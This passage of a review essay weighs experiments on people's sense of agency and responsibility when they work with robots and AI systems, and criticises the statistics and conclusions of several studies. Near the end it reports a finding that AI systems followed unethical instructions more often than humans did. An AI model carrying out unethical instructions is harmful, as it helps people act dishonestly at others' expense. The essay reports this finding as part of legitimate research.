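Researchers infer joint agency when people's time estimates for their partner's actions do not differ from those for their own. This is weak evidence in a small sample, because the smaller the sample, the more likely a test is to miss a real difference. Suppose the two sets of estimates really differ, by a third of the standard deviation of that difference across people. With 30 participants, a standard paired test would detect this only about 42 per cent of the time. In the other 58 per cent, researchers would find no significant difference and could conclude that participants felt joint agency.

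Imprecise estimates have the same effect. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, participants were worse at telling short delays from long ones when they shared control. On average, they estimated the 300 and 700 millisecond delays at 314 and 682 milliseconds when acting alone, but at 387 and 661 with another person. If people judge time less precisely in a shared task, their estimates for their own and their partner's actions will move towards the same middle value, whether or not they feel any shared control.

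This objection applies less to the 2024 study of iCub than to the 2026 study of the human-controlled robot. In the 2024 study, the evidence that joint agency was absent with the mechanical iCub was a difference between own and partner actions, so the task could detect one. In the 2026 study, own and partner actions did not differ in any session, and the task may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference. Researchers can address this by deciding in advance how small a difference would count as none, or by testing how strongly the data support there being no difference. Pascolini and colleagues ran the second kind of test when they compared people's own presses with the experimenter's. After the social game, their data were about nine times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

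The same caution applies to Woolford and Suzuki's argument for predictability, which also depends on a null result. Their study of 41 participants may have been too small to detect a modest effect of the partner on binding.

### Attributed intention and predictability

Neither explanation accounts for all of these results. Attributed intention does not easily explain the ghost button result, unless people saw intentions even in a button that moved by itself. Predictability alone does not easily explain Pascolini and colleagues' second experiment, in which binding differed between the groups even though the robot's press and the range of delays were the same. The visible experimenter might explain that difference, but nobody has yet repeated the study without one.

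Both findings could hold if beliefs about a robot affect how people predict its actions. Pascolini and colleagues suggest something like this, and it fits the cue-integration view. When a robot moves like a person, people may be able to predict its actions from the movement, so their beliefs about its intentions matter little. This would explain why instructions made no difference with the human-controlled robot. When a robot moves like a machine, its movement may be harder to use for prediction, and people may rely more on their beliefs about it. A social encounter could then make a difference, as it did with iCub in 2024.

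Woolford and Suzuki describe a 2019 experiment that adds some support for the importance of movement. Grynszpan and colleagues had participants share control of a device with either a person or a machine that the participants believed was a person. Binding was weaker with the machine, so believing it was a person did not make up for the difference in how it moved. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that this machine was harder to predict than their own computer partner because it sometimes led and sometimes gave way.

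Researchers could separate the explanations by varying belief and predictability in the same experiment. The ghost button would suit this well because it has no human-like movement. They could tell some participants that a timer moves the button and others that an artificial agent decides when to press it, and make the delay before the tone either fixed or variable. If attributed intention matters in its own right, binding should be stronger with the supposed agent even when the delay is the same. If people use beliefs about intention mainly to make up for poor predictions, the instructions should affect binding most when the delay varies.

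## What does this mean for responsibility when people work with machines?

Suppose a nurse and a care robot are both near a patient who starts to fall. The nurse may feel that she has little control over what happens next. She may also feel less responsible because the robot is there, or wait a moment to see whether it moves. If the patient breaks a hip, the hospital may blame her, the robot's maker or nobody. Felt control, felt responsibility, willingness to act and blame from others often go together, but not always. For example, the nurse may feel responsible for a fall she could not have prevented, or be blamed by the hospital when she does not feel responsible.

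In the balloon game, Ciardo and colleagues measured how much control participants felt and how often they acted. They did not ask participants how responsible they felt or whom they would blame for a loss.

### Advice for hospitals and airports

Ciardo and colleagues still conclude that robots in homes, hospitals, schools and airports might discourage people from stepping in, as a crowd of bystanders does. They cite the idea that a weaker sense of agency contributes to diffusion of responsibility. They suggest that robots should ideally be able to detect an emergency and act on it, because the people nearby may not respond quickly enough.

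The evidence for this is thin. Ratings of control fell by about 0.3 points on an 8-point scale, and the study does not show how much later or less often people act for each point lost. The main analysis also covered only trials in which participants stepped in. In the first experiment, participants tapped to stop the balloon at about the same size with Cozmo as alone, and in the third they stopped it slightly earlier with Cozmo. Emergencies are also rare and serious, whereas participants played 60 joint trials for points. The systematic review *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) recommends moving beyond short laboratory tasks to long-term studies in real settings.

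The advice could also backfire, because a robot that handles emergencies gives people less reason to watch for them. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) argue in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that drivers who lose their sense of agency may stop engaging with the road and rely too much on the system. They mention reports of Tesla drivers falling asleep while using Autopilot, and a study in which reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road but did not prevent a crash. These cases show that people disengage, but not that losing their sense of agency is the cause. A robot that responds faster than any person should still act in an emergency, but people may then be less prepared for the emergencies it misses.

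### When waiting makes sense

In the balloon game, a participant might hold back to lose fewer points, without feeling any less responsible. Participants lost 90 points on average when the balloon burst, and about 8 when they stopped it after it had passed half its full size. Cozmo would act in 60 per cent of joint trials if the participant had not. Someone who never tapped would therefore lose an average of 0.4 × 90 = 36 points a trial, compared with about 8 for someone who always stopped the balloon late. But a participant could wait until just after Cozmo usually acted and tap only if the robot had done nothing. If every tap was in time, the average loss would be 0.4 × 8, or about 3 points.

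Waiting is risky because the balloon may burst first. If a share p of last-moment taps comes too late, the average loss is 0.4 × [8(1 − p) + 90p], which is less than 8 points as long as p is below about 0.15. Acting less often beside Cozmo was therefore a good strategy for someone quick enough.

The pump experiment supports this explanation. The faulty pump ended 34.6 per cent of its trials by breaking down, and Cozmo ended 31.2 per cent of joint trials in the first experiment by tapping. People left the task to a device without intentions about as often as they left it to the robot.

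The published percentages also give a rough idea of how well waiting worked. The partner would not act in 40 per cent of shared trials. If the partner was always in time in the rest, every burst happened in that 40 per cent. Dividing the overall burst rate by 0.4 then shows how often the balloon burst when the partner was not going to stop it.

| Partner | Trials the partner ended | Burst rate without the partner | Estimated burst rate when the partner would not act |
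|---|---|---|---|
| Cozmo, first experiment | 31.2% | 20.8% | 36% |
| Faulty pump | 34.6% | 10.9% | 14% |
| Cozmo, third experiment | 43.9% | 9.1% | 19% |
| Human, third experiment | 36.5% | 8.3% | 20% |

These estimates support the practical concern better than the control ratings do. Participants working beside a robot or a person more often failed to step in when their partner did nothing, while the pump made much less difference. But the pump group generally stopped balloons earlier, and some balloons may have burst because Cozmo's tap arrived late over the wireless connection. The pattern could also come from participants deliberately taking a gamble that sometimes failed.

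A more reliable robot would make holding back more attractive. If Cozmo acted in more than about 91 per cent of trials, a participant would lose fewer points by never tapping than by always stopping the balloon late. At 95 per cent, a participant who never tapped would lose 4.5 points a trial, but nobody would stop the balloon in the remaining 5 per cent. In a hospital, a missed emergency does far more harm than a burst balloon, so the same reasoning would favour watching closely, though people may not actually do so.

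### Effort and blame in shared work

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people put less effort into a job they share with a robot. Participants searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects by moving a small window of sharp focus across each blurred image. Some worked alone, while others believed that a robot arm called Panda had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first 240 images but left out five defects in the last 80.

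Among the 42 people in the analysis, those working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects, and those working after the robot Panda found 3.30. Yet both groups searched about the same area for about the same time, and they did not differ significantly in how responsible they said they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw.

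If so, people can do worse work beside a robot without feeling less responsible, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference in felt responsibility. The difference in defects found is also uncertain, because the reported p value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. That difference may have nothing to do with sharing responsibility, because after 240 images without an unmarked defect, people had good reason to stop expecting one.

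*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) does report a drop in felt responsibility among military cadets when they interacted with either of two AI systems. According to the study's preprint, the cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. An implicit measure of agency rose in morally difficult situations, but because this rise was linked to the difficulty of the decision, it does not show that the AI systems strengthened the cadets' implicit sense of agency.

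But people can also assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with another human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people, who imagined a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the members, with 100 meaning that the person being judged was fully responsible. In the first experiment, participants gave themselves 47.8 points when their partner was an AI system and 40.8 when it was a colleague. In the fourth, they judged another employee and gave that person 64.1 points with an AI partner and 55.1 with a colleague.

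Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits that others have set, so they assume the human had more freedom to question or override the decision. In their second experiment, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in responsibility.

This does not contradict the cadet study, because the bank experiments compared an AI partner with a human one, not with working alone. Someone may feel less responsible beside an AI than when working alone, but still take more of the blame than they would beside a colleague. The bank participants also only imagined the work. Still, the results raise the possibility that people who supervise machines feel less in control yet receive more of the blame.

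### Sharing control and giving instructions

In the balloon game, participants felt less control even when they had stopped the balloon themselves. With an assistive robot, a person may feel less control because the machine really has taken some of it. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects. The system combined two commands for the arm's direction:

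output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

The user had full control of the arm's direction at α = 0, while the robot chose it at α = 1, though the arm still moved only while the user operated the joystick. As α rose, participants agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." The comparator account can explain this without assuming that participants attributed intentions to the robot, because the arm increasingly moved in a direction the user had not chosen.

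Assistance also made the arm's path shorter. Across all levels of α, higher agency ratings went with longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues call this a possible trade-off between performance and the sense of agency. The correlation mostly shows that assistance changed both, not that people must feel less control to perform well, since some trials with a lot of assistance combined a nearly optimal path with agency ratings above the middle of the scale.

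People sometimes choose less efficient help. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied when they controlled a robot manually, although a fully autonomous robot took less effort to use. They caution that their own results may not apply to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

Who directs the work also matters. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that people assembling puzzle pieces with a robot felt less constrained and more involved when they directed it than when it set the pace. Only one participant preferred the robot to lead, saying that it seemed to follow a strategy and could be trusted. In a survey of 21 people about household robots, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) found that users' sense of agency fell more when a third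 party programmed or operated the robot than when the robot acted autonomously. Users also cared more about keeping their sense of agency when tasks were riskier.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) examines what happens when a computer carries out a person's instruction. In the second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. Sometimes participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and sometimes they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

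Didion and colleagues report temporal binding between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement. Participants mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they chose its direction, and mostly judged that they had not when the computer chose it. Who chose the direction made no significant difference to binding.

The binding result is weak evidence that binding was present at one interval and absent at the other. The researchers used a regression to adjust the time estimates for the length of each interval, then tested whether the remaining errors differed from zero. These errors average zero across the data by construction, so if one regression covered both intervals, negative errors at one would tend to produce positive errors at the other. The test can still show that the first interval seemed shorter relative to the second.

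Based on these results, Didion and colleagues recommend that systems prompt users to reflect on their responsibility, even if this slows them down. This is sensible for consequential instructions, but they did not test such prompts. Their participants also judged whether they had caused a movement, which is different from accepting responsibility for harm.

### Should a robot seem like a partner or a tool?

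Wykowska's public comments on teamwork suggest that designers might want robots to seem intentional rather than like tools, even if this makes people feel less in control. *What is key to working harmoniously with robots?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, describes the 2024 iCub study by Navare and colleagues. In the article, Wykowska repeats the study's main finding, that people felt joint agency only with a robot presented as an intentional agent. CORDIS concludes that proper teamwork is more likely when people see the robot as intentional and social. That goes further than the evidence, because the study did not test whether the social encounter made the team work better.

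Designers can probably influence how people see a robot. In the experiment by Pascolini and colleagues, a five-minute social game strengthened binding for Cozmo's key presses. But if both of the Genoa group's conclusions are right, the same change would create a feeling of shared control and weaken a person's control over their own actions.

The conflict may depend partly on the task. In the balloon game, one partner's action made the other's unnecessary, whereas the iCub task required people to coordinate with the robot to move a cursor to a target. A nurse and a robot lifting a patient together must coordinate as in the iCub task, but answering an alarm that either could handle is more like the balloon game. For alarms, a hospital could decide in advance who responds, instead of trying to make the robot seem less intentional. For lifting, a more social robot might help people coordinate,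 although the 2026 conference paper by Gao, Wykowska and others suggests that a robot expressing intentionality can also reduce the joint agency people report.

Wykowska has not publicly settled on one of these roles for robots. The abstract of her May 2026 talk in Barcelona, *Sense of Agency in the Context of Human-Robot interaction*, describes robots that researchers can present either as social, intentional partners or as tools. It also mentions the partner's autonomy, which need not vary with how intentional the partner seems. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may work for hours without instructions and still not seem like a social partner.

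### Software agents without a body

Online experiments by Le and colleagues showed that the drop in felt control also occurs with software. In the bank scenarios, people likewise assigned more blame to the machine's human partner even though the machine was an AI system without a body.

Results that depend on a robot's movement are harder to extend to software agents. An agent that drafts an email has no arm that could deviate from the user's command, and it makes no visible key press for the user to represent mentally. Cymek and colleagues chose a robot because they expected social loafing to be strongest with a physical, autonomous partner, and they call for similar tests with AI systems that have no body.

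*AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, in which people acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. The AI systems also followed unethical instructions more often than humans did. Many participants later wanted to do the tasks themselves again.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* connects such behaviour more directly to responsibility. Participants decided how much money to give another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. The second result is a correlation, so people may have used the AI because they thought it would share the responsibility, or they may have assigned it responsibility to justify a choice they had already made.
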